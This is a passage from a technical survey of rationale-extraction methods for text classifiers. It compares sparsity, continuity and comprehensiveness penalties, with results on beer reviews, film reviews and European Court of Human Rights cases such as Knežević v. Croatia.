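On beer reviews, HardKuma selected the requested 13 per cent of words for appearance and 7 per cent each for smell and palate. Its precision was 98.1 per cent for appearance, 96.8 for smell and 89.8 for palate, against 94.8, 95.1 and 80.5 for a rerun of the 2016 model at the same lengths. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length control, because the two models also differ in their distribution and gradient. When Bastings and colleagues tried the same relaxation with the older yes-or-no sampling,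 training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

Control over length is also less dependable than these results suggest. *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) retrained HardKuma on beer reviews with five random seeds, and the average selection ranged from 0 to 17 per cent of the text. F1 against human-marked words ranged from 0 to 90. The results varied this much even after careful tuning, so anyone using the method should train it with several seeds and check the length each time.

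### A prior for each sentence

Paranjape and colleagues start from the information bottleneck, the principle that an intermediate representation should hold as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the input. Here the rationale is the intermediate representation. From this principle they derive a penalty that compares each sentence's selection probability $p_j$ with a fixed prior probability $\pi$:

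$$\beta \sum_j \left[\, p_j \log\frac{p_j}{\pi} + (1-p_j)\log\frac{1-p_j}{1-\pi} \,\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ is the weight. If people mark about a tenth of the text in similar documents, the builder can set $\pi$ to 0.1. Otherwise the builder has to tune $\pi$ too.

Unlike the distance to a target, this penalty is always lower for shorter selections when the selector is certain about every paragraph, as with a fixed penalty per selected paragraph. With $\pi = 0.3$, the penalty is zero for a sentence left at a probability of 0.3, 1.20 for one selected with certainty and 0.36 for one rejected with certainty. If the selector is certain about all 20 paragraphs in the earlier example, the total penalty is 8.8 for selecting two, 12.2 for six and 19.8 for fifteen. The pull towards 30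 per cent comes from the sentences on which the selector stays undecided.

Paranjape and colleagues compared the prior with a penalty that applies only above a limit, using the same target for both. The shares in the table are averages over 100 runs with sampled masks. Both methods kept the same fixed share of each text for the F1 scores, so differences in length do not affect that comparison.

| Dataset | Target share (%) | Share selected, limit | Share selected, prior | Task F1, limit | Task F1, prior |
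|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20 | 17 | 21 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| MultiRC | 25 | 11 | 26 | 61.7 | 62.1 |
| Movies | 40 | 38 | 42 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| BoolQ | 20 | 4 | 22 | 63.7 | 65.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 20 | 10 | 20 | 44.7 | 46.3 |

With a limit, the selection on BoolQ shrank to a fifth of the permitted length. The prior came within two percentage points of the target on every dataset and gave a slightly better classifier on each. Its selections also agreed better with human-marked text on all five datasets. This agreement is stronger evidence of a good selection than hitting the target, because a selector that gave every sentence a probability of exactly $\pi$ would match the target on average while choosing at random.

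A plain penalty per selected sentence gave a lower task F1 than the limit or the prior on every dataset. On Evidence Inference it scored 38.9, while a model with no sparsity penalty scored 43.0. Paranjape and colleagues conclude that this penalty pushes too directly for short selections, which reduces accuracy.

### A fixed budget

Guerreiro and Martins remove the length penalty from the loss and build the limit into the selection step. In SPECTRA, the selector gives each word a score $s_i$, and an optimisation layer inside the network finds the mask

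$$\hat z = \arg\max_{z \in [0,1]^N} \;\sum_i s_i z_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i z_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i z_i \le B.$$

(The full version also rewards selecting neighbouring words.) The solution subtracts the same amount from every score, then clips the results to lie between 0 and 1. If the unclipped scores would exceed the budget, the amount subtracted is just large enough to meet it. For example, if four words have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3 and the budget is one word, subtracting 0.55 gives mask values of 0.65, 0.35, 0 and 0, which add up to 1.

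The calculation uses no random draws and has an exact gradient, so it avoids the noise of REINFORCE. It also needs no sparsity weight. However, the budget limits the sum of the mask values, so in the example two words are partially selected on a budget of one. Anyone who wants a strict word count still has to convert these values into a yes-or-no selection.

Guerreiro and Martins tested SPECTRA on five datasets. Their versions of the 2016 model tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so they had to impose a fixed selection length at test time. On hotel reviews, SPECTRA's classification F1 averaged 91 over five seeds, ranging from 90 to 92. The original REINFORCE version averaged 66 when it kept its highest-scoring words, and HardKuma scored 90.

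Which method agreed better with human-marked words depended on the dataset. On beer reviews, SPECTRA averaged an F1 of 61 (range 56 to 68), while HardKuma averaged 37 because some of its runs failed. On hotel reviews, HardKuma scored higher, 52 to 37. The budget makes the length predictable, but it does not always lead to better evidence.

### *Knežević v. Croatia*

All these methods need a number to set the rationale's length, and a single number can be badly wrong for a particular case. In *Knežević v. Croatia*, the courts repeatedly extended the pre-trial detention of a man accused of drug trafficking. The court model correctly predicted an allegation under Article 5, the right to liberty. The legal expert had marked 10 of the 15 paragraphs of facts as relevant, but the model, trained to select about 30 per cent, selected five.

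Even if all five paragraphs the model selected were among the expert's ten, recall could not exceed 50 per cent and F1 could not exceed 0.67. Mean R-precision does not remove the handicap. By the usual definition, it is calculated over ten paragraphs here, so a model that supplies only five can score at most 0.5. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that the preset length put the model at a disadvantage. They also write that it found "most of the relevant facts", which cannot be right if the expert marked ten.

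The target was generally too low to cover the paragraphs the expert marked, which averaged 36 per cent across his 50 cases. Automatic labels miss some relevant paragraphs, so a target based on them tends to be too low.

### One length or many

Chalkidis and colleagues apply their penalty to each case separately, so selecting all the evidence in a case that has an unusually large amount counts as an error. Suppose two cases have 15 paragraphs each, with seven relevant in one and two in the other. Selecting exactly those paragraphs gives nine out of 30, which meets a 30 per cent target overall, but both cases incur a penalty because each misses the target by about 16.7 percentage points.

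A simple remedy is to penalise the average share over a batch of cases instead, which would make the penalty zero in this example. HardKuma's constraint already works this way, because it uses one $\lambda$ for all texts, so an excess in one cancels a shortfall in another. A fixed penalty per selected word also lets the length of the selection vary with the amount of evidence, but the builder cannot choose the average length in advance.

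Paranjape and colleagues intend their prior to hold on average over the training set, and the number of selected sentences varied more between texts than it did under the limit, with a variance of 1.91 against 0.84 on BoolQ. But they fix the share again at test time, so their results don't show whether letting the length vary would give readers better rationales.

### Whether shorter rationales help readers

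The preference for short rationales began as an assumption. Lei and colleagues write that they "will assume that a short selection is interpretable" and then focus on keeping it sufficient.

There is good evidence that models can work from short selections. Lei and colleagues tested how well their model ranked similar questions on Ask Ubuntu, using mean average precision (higher is better). The model scored 53.0 with the full body of the question and 54.6 with a rationale containing 12 per cent of the words. Much of the body was noise, and question titles alone scored higher still, at 60.0. On short movie-review sentences with five sentiment classes, Bastings and colleagues' model needed about 40 per cent of the text to approach the test accuracy of the full-text model (45.8 per cent against 47.4).

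These results concern networks, and people may need more text. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They built a model that extracts rationales of any chosen length, then asked people to judge a text's sentiment from the rationale alone. Rationales that were too short helped people no more than randomly masked text did. This is direct evidence, at least for sentiment, against selecting only the minimum text the classifier needs.

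More than the total number of words matters to a reader. The lawyer in the study by Namazov and colleagues found the longer hand-marked passages far more sufficient than the automatic fragments, even though the hand-marked passages had fewer words in total.

A reader may not need every relevant paragraph either. The five that the model selected in *Knežević* describe extensions of the detention by three different courts or judges, including one extension beyond the legal two-year limit. Several paragraphs it left out report further extensions on the same grounds. When the legal expert reviewed his annotations, he found that part of a marked rationale could be enough to justify an allegation. A selection with a recall of 50 per cent might therefore still convince a lawyer, but Chalkidis and colleagues did not have the resources to ask lawyers to judge the model's selections.

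## Continuity: whether selected text must be adjacent

A sparsity penalty counts the selected units but ignores their positions, so eight paragraphs scattered across a judgment cost exactly as much as eight in a row. The continuity penalty depends on position. It counts switches, the places where a selected unit sits next to an unselected one. With $z_i$ as the mask entry for unit $i$ and $N$ units in the text, Chalkidis and colleagues define it as

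$$L_{\text{continuity}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} |z_i - z_{i-1}|$$

Each term is 1 where two neighbours differ and 0 where they match. The mask 0 1 1 0 1 has three switches out of a possible four, for a penalty of 0.75. The mask 0 1 1 1 0 also selects three units but has only two switches, so its penalty is 0.5.

Lei and colleagues, who introduced the penalty, count the switches without dividing by the text length. Selecting an isolated word in the middle of a text then adds $\lambda_s + 2\lambda_c$ to the total penalty, $\lambda_s$ for the word and $\lambda_c$ for each of the two switches. Selecting another word next to it adds only $\lambda_s$. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* instead caps the number of switches. A cap of six would allow three separate phrases in the middle of a text without penalty, but not a fourth.

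*SemViQA* (2025), which describes a fact-checking system for Vietnamese, uses a softer version that averages the squared difference between the selection probabilities of neighbouring words. This penalty has an ordinary gradient, but it favours gradual changes. Before averaging, a jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, while a rise in ten steps of 0.1 adds only 0.1 in total. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the probabilities change more gradually at the ends of a phrase, without joining any phrases.

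### Why phrases help readers

Lei and colleagues wanted the selected words to form phrases, because isolated words are hard to interpret. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give the example of "good", which means something quite different after "not". A reader who sees only "good" can't tell whether "not" came before it. Recent word-level work keeps the requirement for the same reason. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes penalties that encourage compact and coherent selections as the usual way to make rationales "human-intelligible".

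Jain and colleagues compared unbroken and scattered selections. Their method gives every word an importance score and trains a separate classifier on the selected words. They selected either the unbroken span of $k$ words with the highest total score or the $k$ highest-scoring words wherever they occur. This tests continuity more strictly than a penalty does, because the first option allows only one block.

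Choosing scattered words or a single block made little difference to the classifier. Jain and colleagues tested both rules with two ways of scoring words, and with the older models of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings and colleagues, on up to five datasets. Of the 19 resulting pairs of F1 scores, scattered words scored higher in nine, the single block scored higher in eight, and two were ties. No gap was larger than six points.

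The difference was much larger for people. Three crowd workers saw only the selected words from each of 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC reading-comprehension items, then chose a label and rated how easy the text was to read from 1 to 5. Each cell below gives the result for one block, then for scattered words.

| Source of the selection | Films, accuracy (%) | Films, readability | MultiRC, accuracy (%) | MultiRC, readability |
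|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84 / 65 | 3.80 / 2.07 | 65 / 58 | 3.49 / 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues' model | 88 / 84 | 4.17 / 2.90 | 57 / 66 | 3.63 / 2.19 |
| Jain and colleagues' model | 92 / 87 | 3.88 / 3.63 | 69 / 65 | 3.68 / 2.50 |

The block was easier to read in all six comparisons, usually by more than a point, and led to more correct labels in five. The exception is the older model on MultiRC, where readability rose from 2.19 to 3.63 but accuracy fell from 66 to 57 per cent, perhaps because a block can miss the sentence that answers the question.

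### Readability without faithfulness

The random selections show the limits of the readability ratings. A random block from a film review scored 3.80, almost the same as the passages that people had marked as evidence (3.82). Nothing about a random block reflects how a model reached its decision, so its readability must come from the text being unbroken. (The 84 per cent accuracy is less surprising than it looks. The blocks covered about 30 per cent of reviews averaging 728 words, and any 200 words of a film review will often give away the verdict.)

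The formula supports the same conclusion because it depends only on the mask, not on the label or the prediction. A block of irrelevant paragraphs therefore receives the same penalty as an equally long block of evidence. Continuity can make a rationale easier to read, but it does not by itself make the rationale faithful.

An experiment by Brinner and Zarrieß supports this for words. They developed MaRC, one of the two methods that Namazov and colleagues tested on court cases. It spreads each word's weight to its neighbours along a bell curve and rewards wide curves rather than counting switches, so nearby words tend to get similar mask values. Brinner and Zarrieß removed the reward for wide curves and measured the effect on film reviews.

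| | With the reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Span agreement with people, F1 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Word agreement with people, F1 | 0.473 | 0.447 |
| Sufficiency score (lower is better) | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Comprehensiveness score (higher is better) | 0.518 | 0.535 |

The span score counts a human-marked passage as found only if its intersection with a selected passage is more than half of their union. Without the reward, this score fell by almost half, while the two faithfulness scores barely changed, and in opposite directions. This result comes from one dataset and a method applied after training, but it is what one would expect if smoothness mainly affects the form of a rationale.

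Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, drop the fixed preference for contiguous blocks. For each text, their method, ISR, can choose either the best unbroken span or the highest-scoring separate words, whichever changes the prediction more when removed. They report more comprehensive rationales when ISR can choose the rationale type, length and scoring method for each text. Some of that gain is built in, because ISR chooses by nearly the same quantity that the comprehensiveness score measures.

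Unbroken spans of words are not always readable either. For the court cases, Namazov and colleagues restricted ISR to unbroken spans of at least five tokens. One selection from *Malayevy v. Russia* is the fragment "the neighbours . 11 . on 5", which apparently joins the end of one paragraph to the number and first words of the next. To be readable, a selection also has to follow sentence and paragraph boundaries.

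### What the penalty costs when evidence is scattered

A selector that picks whole paragraphs never cuts a sentence in half. Chalkidis and colleagues expected a continuity regulariser to be of no use in court cases because the numbered paragraphs are mostly self-contained. A reader can usually understand paragraph 20 straight after paragraph 8.

The penalty can also do harm because the evidence in a case is often spread out. In *Brajović*, the evidence of delay is in paragraphs 8 and 20 to 22. Selecting only these four paragraphs takes two more switches than selecting everything from 8 to 22, so adding the eleven paragraphs in between lowers the penalty.

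An invented case with 25 paragraphs illustrates the problem. Eight paragraphs are relevant, the even-numbered ones from 2 to 16, so no two are adjacent. The sparsity target is 30 per cent and both penalties have a weight of 0.1.

| Selection | Switches | Weighted sparsity | Weighted continuity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 relevant paragraphs, scattered | 16 | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| 8 paragraphs in one block | 2 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
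| All 15 paragraphs from 2 to 16 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| All 25 paragraphs | 0 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.070 |

The correct selection has almost the same total penalty as selecting the whole case, so the two penalties together give the model little incentive to be selective. Selecting one block of eight paragraphs instead lowers the total penalty by 0.058 but omits at least half of the evidence, because no eight consecutive paragraphs contain more than four relevant ones. Filling the gaps in the correct selection keeps all the evidence and lowers the penalty by 0.030, but adds seven irrelevant paragraphs. Training will favour this longer selection over the correct one unless the extra paragraphs raise the classification loss by more than 0.030, which is unlikely.

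The number of switches also depends on a block's position, because the formula counts none at the beginning or end of the text. A block that starts with the first paragraph has one switch, while a block in the middle has two. This slightly favours opening paragraphs, which in these judgments often state when the applicant was born and where they live.

### The test on court cases

Chalkidis and colleagues tried two non-zero continuity weights on the development cases, with the sparsity weight fixed at 0.1. Each row shows the average of five training runs.

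| Continuity weight | Paragraphs selected (%) | Articles, micro-F1 | Silver mRP | Silver F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7 ± 1.1 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 39.0 ± 4.9 | 35.9 ± 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 31.3 ± 2.5 | 73.2 ± 0.8 | 34.1 ± 6.3 | 30.9 ± 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 49.4 ± 20.6 | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 23.9 ± 1.6 | 26.1 ± 8.2 |

At a weight of 0.01, the mRP is 4.9 points lower, but that is no more than the spread between runs, so this row alone is weak evidence of harm. The harm is clear at 0.1, where the mRP drops by 15 points and falls below that of randomly chosen paragraphs, which score 30.7 on the test cases with a similar share of silver paragraphs. The average selection grows to almost half the case and varies widely between runs, which could happen if some runs filled the gaps between relevant paragraphs.

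The longer selections don't explain the drop in mRP, since this score uses only the paragraphs the model ranks highest. The advantage for opening paragraphs may have contributed, but that is a guess. Classification F1 hardly changes in any row.

Chalkidis and colleagues left continuity out of their later experiments based on tests of two non-zero weights on development cases from one dataset. The tests show that a weight of 0.1 is harmful alongside their sparsity penalty, but a much smaller weight might be harmless. They measured agreement with silver labels taken from the court's citations, and did not test whether the continuity penalty made the selections easier to read, which is its main purpose.

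Two errors are easy to make when copying these results:

- Some text versions of the paper appear to give 0.9 as the best continuity weight. The best weight is 0, and the 9 is a footnote mark that text extraction has attached to it. The sweep did not include 0.9.
- The paper reports what appears to be the same baseline in three places with different rationale scores. As noted earlier, the comparison of encoder designs has the continuity sweep's F1 of 35.9 and mRP of 39.0 the other way round. The sparsity sweep gives a third version, 39.1 and 39.0.

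The version in the continuity sweep is probably right, because mRP is a few points higher than F1 there, as in nearly all of the paper's other results. The other rows of the encoder comparison follow the same pattern, so the two values are probably swapped in just that one row. The 39.1 in the sparsity sweep has the same spread as the 35.9 elsewhere (± 4.7), which suggests a typo. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion about continuity, because both scores fall as the weight rises.

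### Where adjacency may still help

The argument against continuity holds only if each unit makes sense alone, and even the court's paragraphs don't always. For example, the sentence about the poem in a second newspaper is unclear without the paragraph before it. Sentences depend on their neighbours more often than paragraphs do, because words like "it" and "this" refer back to earlier text.

*SCAR* (Langlois, 2026) measures how much neighbouring passages can matter in retrieval, where a program fetches passages for a language model to answer from. The study split four long documents (an internet standard, the EU's data protection regulation, a company's annual report and a merger agreement) into chunks of about 600 characters. Splitting text this way can separate a table's header from its rows or break a legal definition in two. For 160 of the study's questions, the evidence was spread over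 two or more neighbouring chunks.

On those questions, the five most relevant chunks contained 83.0 per cent of the evidence. Adding the chunks on both sides of each one raised this to 96.7 per cent, but also doubled the text to about ten chunks. Ten chunks chosen by relevance alone contained roughly 93 per cent, so adjacency itself added about four points on questions designed to need it. Another 160 questions had their answer in a single chunk, so the neighbours only added text.

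Langlois also tested a stronger model that rescored each candidate chunk separately against the question. The eight chunks it ranked highest contained only 85.4 per cent of the evidence, because it tended to rank the second half of a split passage low. The second half often lacks the keywords that make the first half look relevant. A rationale selector that scores each unit in isolation could make the same mistake. The court model has some protection against this because it computes its selection probabilities from vectors that include the context.

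A switch penalty is a crude way to handle split evidence because it treats every gap alike. SCAR adds a neighbouring chunk only if it is itself relevant to the question, after a small deduction if its content differs from the chunk already retrieved. This found 92.8 per cent of the evidence with fewer than eight chunks. *S2G-RAG* (2026), a system for questions that require several documents, applies a similar idea to sentences. It instructs the language model to prefer sentences that are understandable alone, and to add only the extra sentences needed when a selected one depends on nearby context.

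## Comprehensiveness: leaving no useful evidence outside the selection

Sparsity and continuity depend only on which positions the mask selects, so a rationale can satisfy both and contain no evidence. In the extreme case, called degeneration, a selector might pick the first word for "negative" and the last word for "positive". To do this, it must already have predicted the label from the full text, and the one-word rationale doesn't show a user how it made that prediction.

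*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the source of this toy case, also found signs of degeneration in practice. It trained the design of Lei and colleagues on short passages about the appearance of beers, with penalties for selecting more than 20 per cent of the words or more than three separate pieces. The selector mostly picked colours. One positive passage mentions a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam that clings to the glass), but the rationale was "dark-brown/black color". Most of these passages begin with the colour, so the selector could have learned to use some colours as a code for positive and others for negative. The model was right on 76.4 per cent of the development passages, against 82.3 per cent for a classifier that read the whole passage. This evidence is indirect, since colour is part of how a beer looks, but "dark-brown/black color" alone doesn't show that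 the passage is positive.

### A third player

To detect evidence outside the rationale, the same paper adds a complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the complement alone. Training then adjusts the selector so that the predictor does well and the complement predictor does badly.

Let $L_p$ be the classification loss from the rationale and $L_p^c$ the classification loss from the complement. The comprehensiveness loss is

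$$L_{\text{comprehensiveness}} = \max(L_p - L_p^c + h,\; 0),$$

where $h$ is a margin that the builder chooses. The penalty is zero once the complement's loss exceeds the rationale's by at least $h$. With $h = 0.3$, a loss of 0.40 from the rationale and 0.50 from the complement give a penalty of 0.20. If the selector moves a telling phrase into the rationale and the complement's loss rises to 0.70, the penalty disappears.

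In the toy case both losses are close to zero, because the predictor has learned the code and the complement predictor receives almost the entire text. The penalty is therefore close to $h$, and the way to reduce it is to move real evidence into the rationale.

The margin also has an upper limit. A complement predictor whose input contains no useful evidence can still learn how common each label is. With two equally common labels, it will output 0.5, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Even if predictions from the rationale are perfect, the average gap between the two losses cannot exceed $\ln 2$ when the complement predictor is well trained, so a larger margin would penalise a perfect selection.

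### What the theorem assumes

The paper proves that a mask is a global optimum of the training objective if it meets three conditions:

- The rationale predicts the label as well as the full text does.
- The complement leaves at least $h$ more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does.
- The selection stays within its caps on length and on switches.

Uncertainty here means conditional entropy. $H(Y \mid R)$ is the average loss of the best possible predictor of the label $Y$ that sees only the rationale $R$.

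The proof takes the terms of the objective one at a time. It assumes predictors powerful enough to reach the best possible loss, so that $L_p = H(Y \mid R)$ and $L_p^c = H(Y \mid R^c)$, where $R^c$ is the complement. The rationale comes from the text $X$, so it cannot contain more information than $X$, and $H(Y \mid R) \ge H(Y \mid X)$. The two are equal exactly when the rationale is sufficient. The comprehensiveness loss is zero exactly when the complement meets the margin, and the sparsity and continuity losses are zero within their caps. A mask that meets all the conditions minimises every term at once, so it minimises their sum whatever the weights. (The paper prints both classification losses with a minus sign, which would reverse the game. The argument works once the sign is removed.)

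The theorem is only useful if such a mask exists. When there is too much evidence to fit under the length cap, at least one condition must be violated, and the weights determine which. The experiments also do not optimise exactly the objective in the proof, because the paper replaces both classification losses with accuracy to keep the REINFORCE rewards bounded.

The three conditions also fail to exclude some codes. A rationale could contain all the evidence plus a comma that signals "negative", and the predictor might use only the comma. The complement would be uninformative, so the penalty would be zero. According to later work cited by Liu and colleagues, degeneration is more complicated than researchers first thought, and some proposed remedies are not guaranteed to prevent it.

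### Results on beer reviews

The main test is to predict whether a full beer review is positive or negative about appearance. It includes the 2016 selector and an "introspective" selector, which also receives the label that an ordinary classifier predicts from the full text, so that it can select evidence for that label. This extra input makes degeneration easier, because the selector only has to pass on a label it already has.

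| | Accuracy, 10% selected | Precision, 10% selected | Accuracy, 20% selected | Recall, 20% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.70 | 17.75 | 72.31 | 19.84 |
| 2016 selector | 82.05 | 86.14 | 83.88 | 79.98 |
| 2016 selector, third player | 83.45 | 86.54 | 84.25 | 85.16 |
| Introspective selector | 87.10 | 68.37 | 87.50 | 59.63 |
| Introspective selector, third player | 86.16 | 85.67 | 86.86 | 79.40 |

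The human-marked text covers about 18 per cent of the words, so a selection of 20 per cent can include nearly all of it. At that length, the third player raises the 2016 selector's recall by about five points and the introspective selector's by almost 20.

The introspective selector without a third player shows how degeneration can appear in the scores. Its accuracy of 87.50 nearly matches the 87.59 of a classifier that reads the full text, but its rationales miss two fifths of the marked words. Anyone who checked only accuracy would prefer this model to all the others. With the third player, its recall is still slightly below that of the plain 2016 selector, so here the penalty mainly offsets the harm caused by the extra input.

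The paper also measured how well a network could predict the label from the complement. It did this on the short passages about appearance, with rationales of about eight words, and on a second task in which the model assigns the relation between two marked words in a sentence to one of 19 classes.

| Accuracy (%) | Beer, rationale | Beer, complement | Relations, rationale | Relations, complement |
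|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text as rationale | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| 2016 selector | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| 2016 selector, third player | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Introspective selector | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| Introspective selector, third player | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

For the introspective selector, adding the third player lowers accuracy on the complement by 12 points for beer reviews and 27 for relation classification. For the 2016 selector on beer reviews, the drop is only 1.4 points. In every version, accuracy on the complement stays well above the 51.3 per cent that a network reaches with no text, so plenty of evidence remains outside the rationale.

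The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the third player. For models without one, the paper trained a separate predictor on the complement. For models with one, it apparently reports results from the game's own complement predictor, which the selector was trained against. A new predictor trained on the same complement might do better.

As a more independent check, two people read beer passages with the rationale blanked out, guessed whether each was positive or negative, and then said whether the remaining text had been enough to tell. They had to guess first because otherwise they might have answered "not enough" to save time. With the 2016 selector's rationales removed, they found the remaining text insufficient in 43.5 per cent of cases and guessed 63.5 per cent correctly. For the introspective selector with a third player, the figures were 54.0 and 58.0 per cent. Random guessing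 would give 50 per cent, so the new rationales left less evidence behind, but still some. This test changed the selector and added the third player at the same time, but the introspective selector alone left more evidence behind in the network tests, so the third player probably explains the improvement.

### Results on other texts

In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) reran the two-player and three-player designs on film reviews and invasion biology abstracts. The task for the abstracts is to identify which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses.

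| | Films, two players | Films, three players | Abstracts, two players | Abstracts, three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness score | 0.210 | 0.354 | 0.367 | 0.472 |
| Word agreement with people, F1 | 0.508 | 0.465 | 0.270 | 0.286 |
| Classification F1 | 0.930 | 0.955 | 0.753 | 0.703 |

The third player raised the comprehensiveness score on both datasets, as expected, since the loss and the score target similar things. Agreement with human annotations fell on the film reviews and hardly changed on the abstracts. A selection can therefore contain more of the text the network uses without containing more of what people would mark.

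In an earlier experiment on film reviews, by contrast, the complement term improved word agreement. When Brinner and Zarrieß removed it from MaRC, their method for explaining a trained classifier, word agreement fell from 0.473 to 0.396 and the comprehensiveness score fell from 0.518 to 0.304. The results may differ because MaRC leaves the classifier unchanged while it looks for a mask, whereas all three networks in the game change at the same time. The test also favours long selections, because its human-marked rationales cover 31.4 per cent of the words on average, compared with 7.2 per cent in the dataset's original annotations.

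### Finding every insult

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) had independently built a similar three-player model a year earlier in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, as a later version of *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* acknowledges. They wanted to find all the personal attacks in a Wikipedia comment. If a comment contains three insults, one is enough to classify it, so a sparse rationale may show only one. If a moderator removes the comment, its writer could then conclude that the other two were acceptable.

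Their penalty is the squared difference between the complement predictor's output and its output for a blank text. They set this default output to 0.05, because a comment with no visible attack should count as harmless. If a leftover insult raises the output to 0.65, the penalty is 0.36. The penalty is zero only when the two outputs are equal, so it is stricter than the margin loss, which just requires the complement to predict worse than the rationale.

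Carton and colleagues also noticed that gaps in the complement can reveal the label. If the selector blanks out insults and leaves harmless comments alone, the complement predictor can identify an attack from any gap, even when no insult remains. They therefore gave half the comments in each training batch another comment's mask, pairing the most aggressive comments with the least aggressive. Some harmless comments then had gaps and some attacks stayed visible, so the predictor had to use the remaining words.

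| Words compared with human marking | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| With the default output set to 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| With the default and the complement penalty | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Average human annotator | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The complement penalty raised recall from 0.49 to 0.58 without lowering precision. Setting a sensible default improved F1 by about as much and requires changing only one number. Classification accuracy was 95 per cent for all three models. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because Carton and colleagues tuned the settings on comments in which people had marked the attacks.

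They were surprised that recall was so high without the penalty. In theory a sparse selector should find only one attack, and so miss others in the 29 per cent of attacking comments that contained more than one. To find out why it didn't, they removed one phrase at a time from rationales that had several. In 65 per cent of cases the removal lowered the total loss, so the phrase was unnecessary. But removing the other phrases raised the loss so much that the average effect was an increase. A selector that cannot identify which phrases are essential therefore does better if it includes some extra ones. With the complement penalty, the share of unnecessary phrases fell to 47 per cent.

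### A separate game for each class

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) addresses degeneration without a complement predictor. The method selects evidence for each label separately, so a review can have one rationale for "positive" and another for "negative". In one mixed beer review, the model selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" for positive and "really light body like water" for negative.

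The game for "positive" has three players. One selector takes positive reviews and picks text that supports the label. Another takes negative reviews and picks text that could pass for a selection from a positive one. A discriminator receives a selection and estimates which kind of review it came from. The first selector is trained to make that estimate correct, and the second to make it wrong. The game for "negative" works the same way with the labels reversed.

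Suppose that "frothy" appears in 30 per cent of positive reviews and 5 per cent of negative ones, while 95 per cent of both contain a comma. If the selector for positive reviews always picks a comma, its opponent can do the same, and the discriminator learns nothing. If it picks "frothy" wherever it can, the word will be in 30 per cent of its selections, but its opponent can use it in only 5 per cent. The code therefore fails and the real evidence works. For each word, the opponent's best frequency is

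$$\min(\text{frequency in the selections it imitates},\ \text{frequency in its own reviews}).$$

The proof treats a text as a bag of words that occur independently given the label, and assumes that the model selects each word independently. It does not cover codes based on position, such as the first and last word, because a bag of words has no order.

Chang and colleagues compared their method's selections on beer reviews with passages marked by people. The method's F1 was 59.9 for appearance and 50.9 for palate, compared with 56.2 and 47.5 for the 2016 design, but for aroma it was only 40.1, compared with 57.3. They suggest that the marked passages on aroma often mix praise and criticism, while their method selects only the text that supports one label. It may then add words about other aspects to reach the required length.

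This game makes codes ineffective, but it doesn't require the selector to include all the evidence for a label. It also doesn't classify texts, as Chalkidis and colleagues point out, so it could not replace the court model without a separate classifier.

### Why one margin does not suit many labels

The court model predicts 40 labels at once, and the margin loss adds up their cross-entropies before comparing the rationale with the complement. Evidence for one article can therefore hide missing evidence for another. In a case with allegations under Articles 3 and 6, for example, a rationale with strong evidence for Article 3 could satisfy the loss even if it omits evidence for Article 6.

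| | Probability of Article 3 | Probability of Article 6 | Cross-entropy | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the rationale | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.715 | 0.55 |
| From the complement | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.715 | 0.45 |

Both cross-entropies are $-\ln 0.18$, so under the margin loss the rationale is no better than its complement. Comparing probabilities instead puts the rationale ahead by 0.1. The problem is that the rationale contains the evidence for Article 3 while the complement contains most of the evidence for Article 6, and neither total shows this.

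Chalkidis and colleagues say a margin is hard to set here because cross-entropy has no upper limit, some articles are much more common than others, and some are easier to predict. Without an upper limit, one label can dominate the loss. If the complement's probability for a correct article falls from 0.01 to 0.001, its loss rises by 2.3, which could satisfy the margin by itself while strong evidence for another article stays outside the selection.

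The differences in frequency matter because of the ceiling described earlier. Article 6 appears in 5,437 of the 9,000 training cases, and a predictor that uses only this frequency has an average loss of about 0.67. For Article 11, with 162 cases, the same calculation gives 0.09. A margin of 0.3 is therefore possible for Article 6 but not, at least on average, for Article 11.

### Three versions for court cases

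Besides the original comparison of losses, Chalkidis and colleagues tried a version that compares probabilities. Let $t_i$ be 1 for an alleged article and −1 for any other, let $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_i^c$ be the probabilities from the rationale and the complement, and let $|A| = 40$ be the number of articles. The loss then simplifies to

$$h - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{|A|} t_i\,\big(\hat y_i - \hat y_i^c\big).$$

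Their third version ignores the predictions and compares the pooled document vectors, $D_M$ from the rationale and $D_M^c$ from the complement:

$$\left|\cos(D_M, D_M^c)\right|$$

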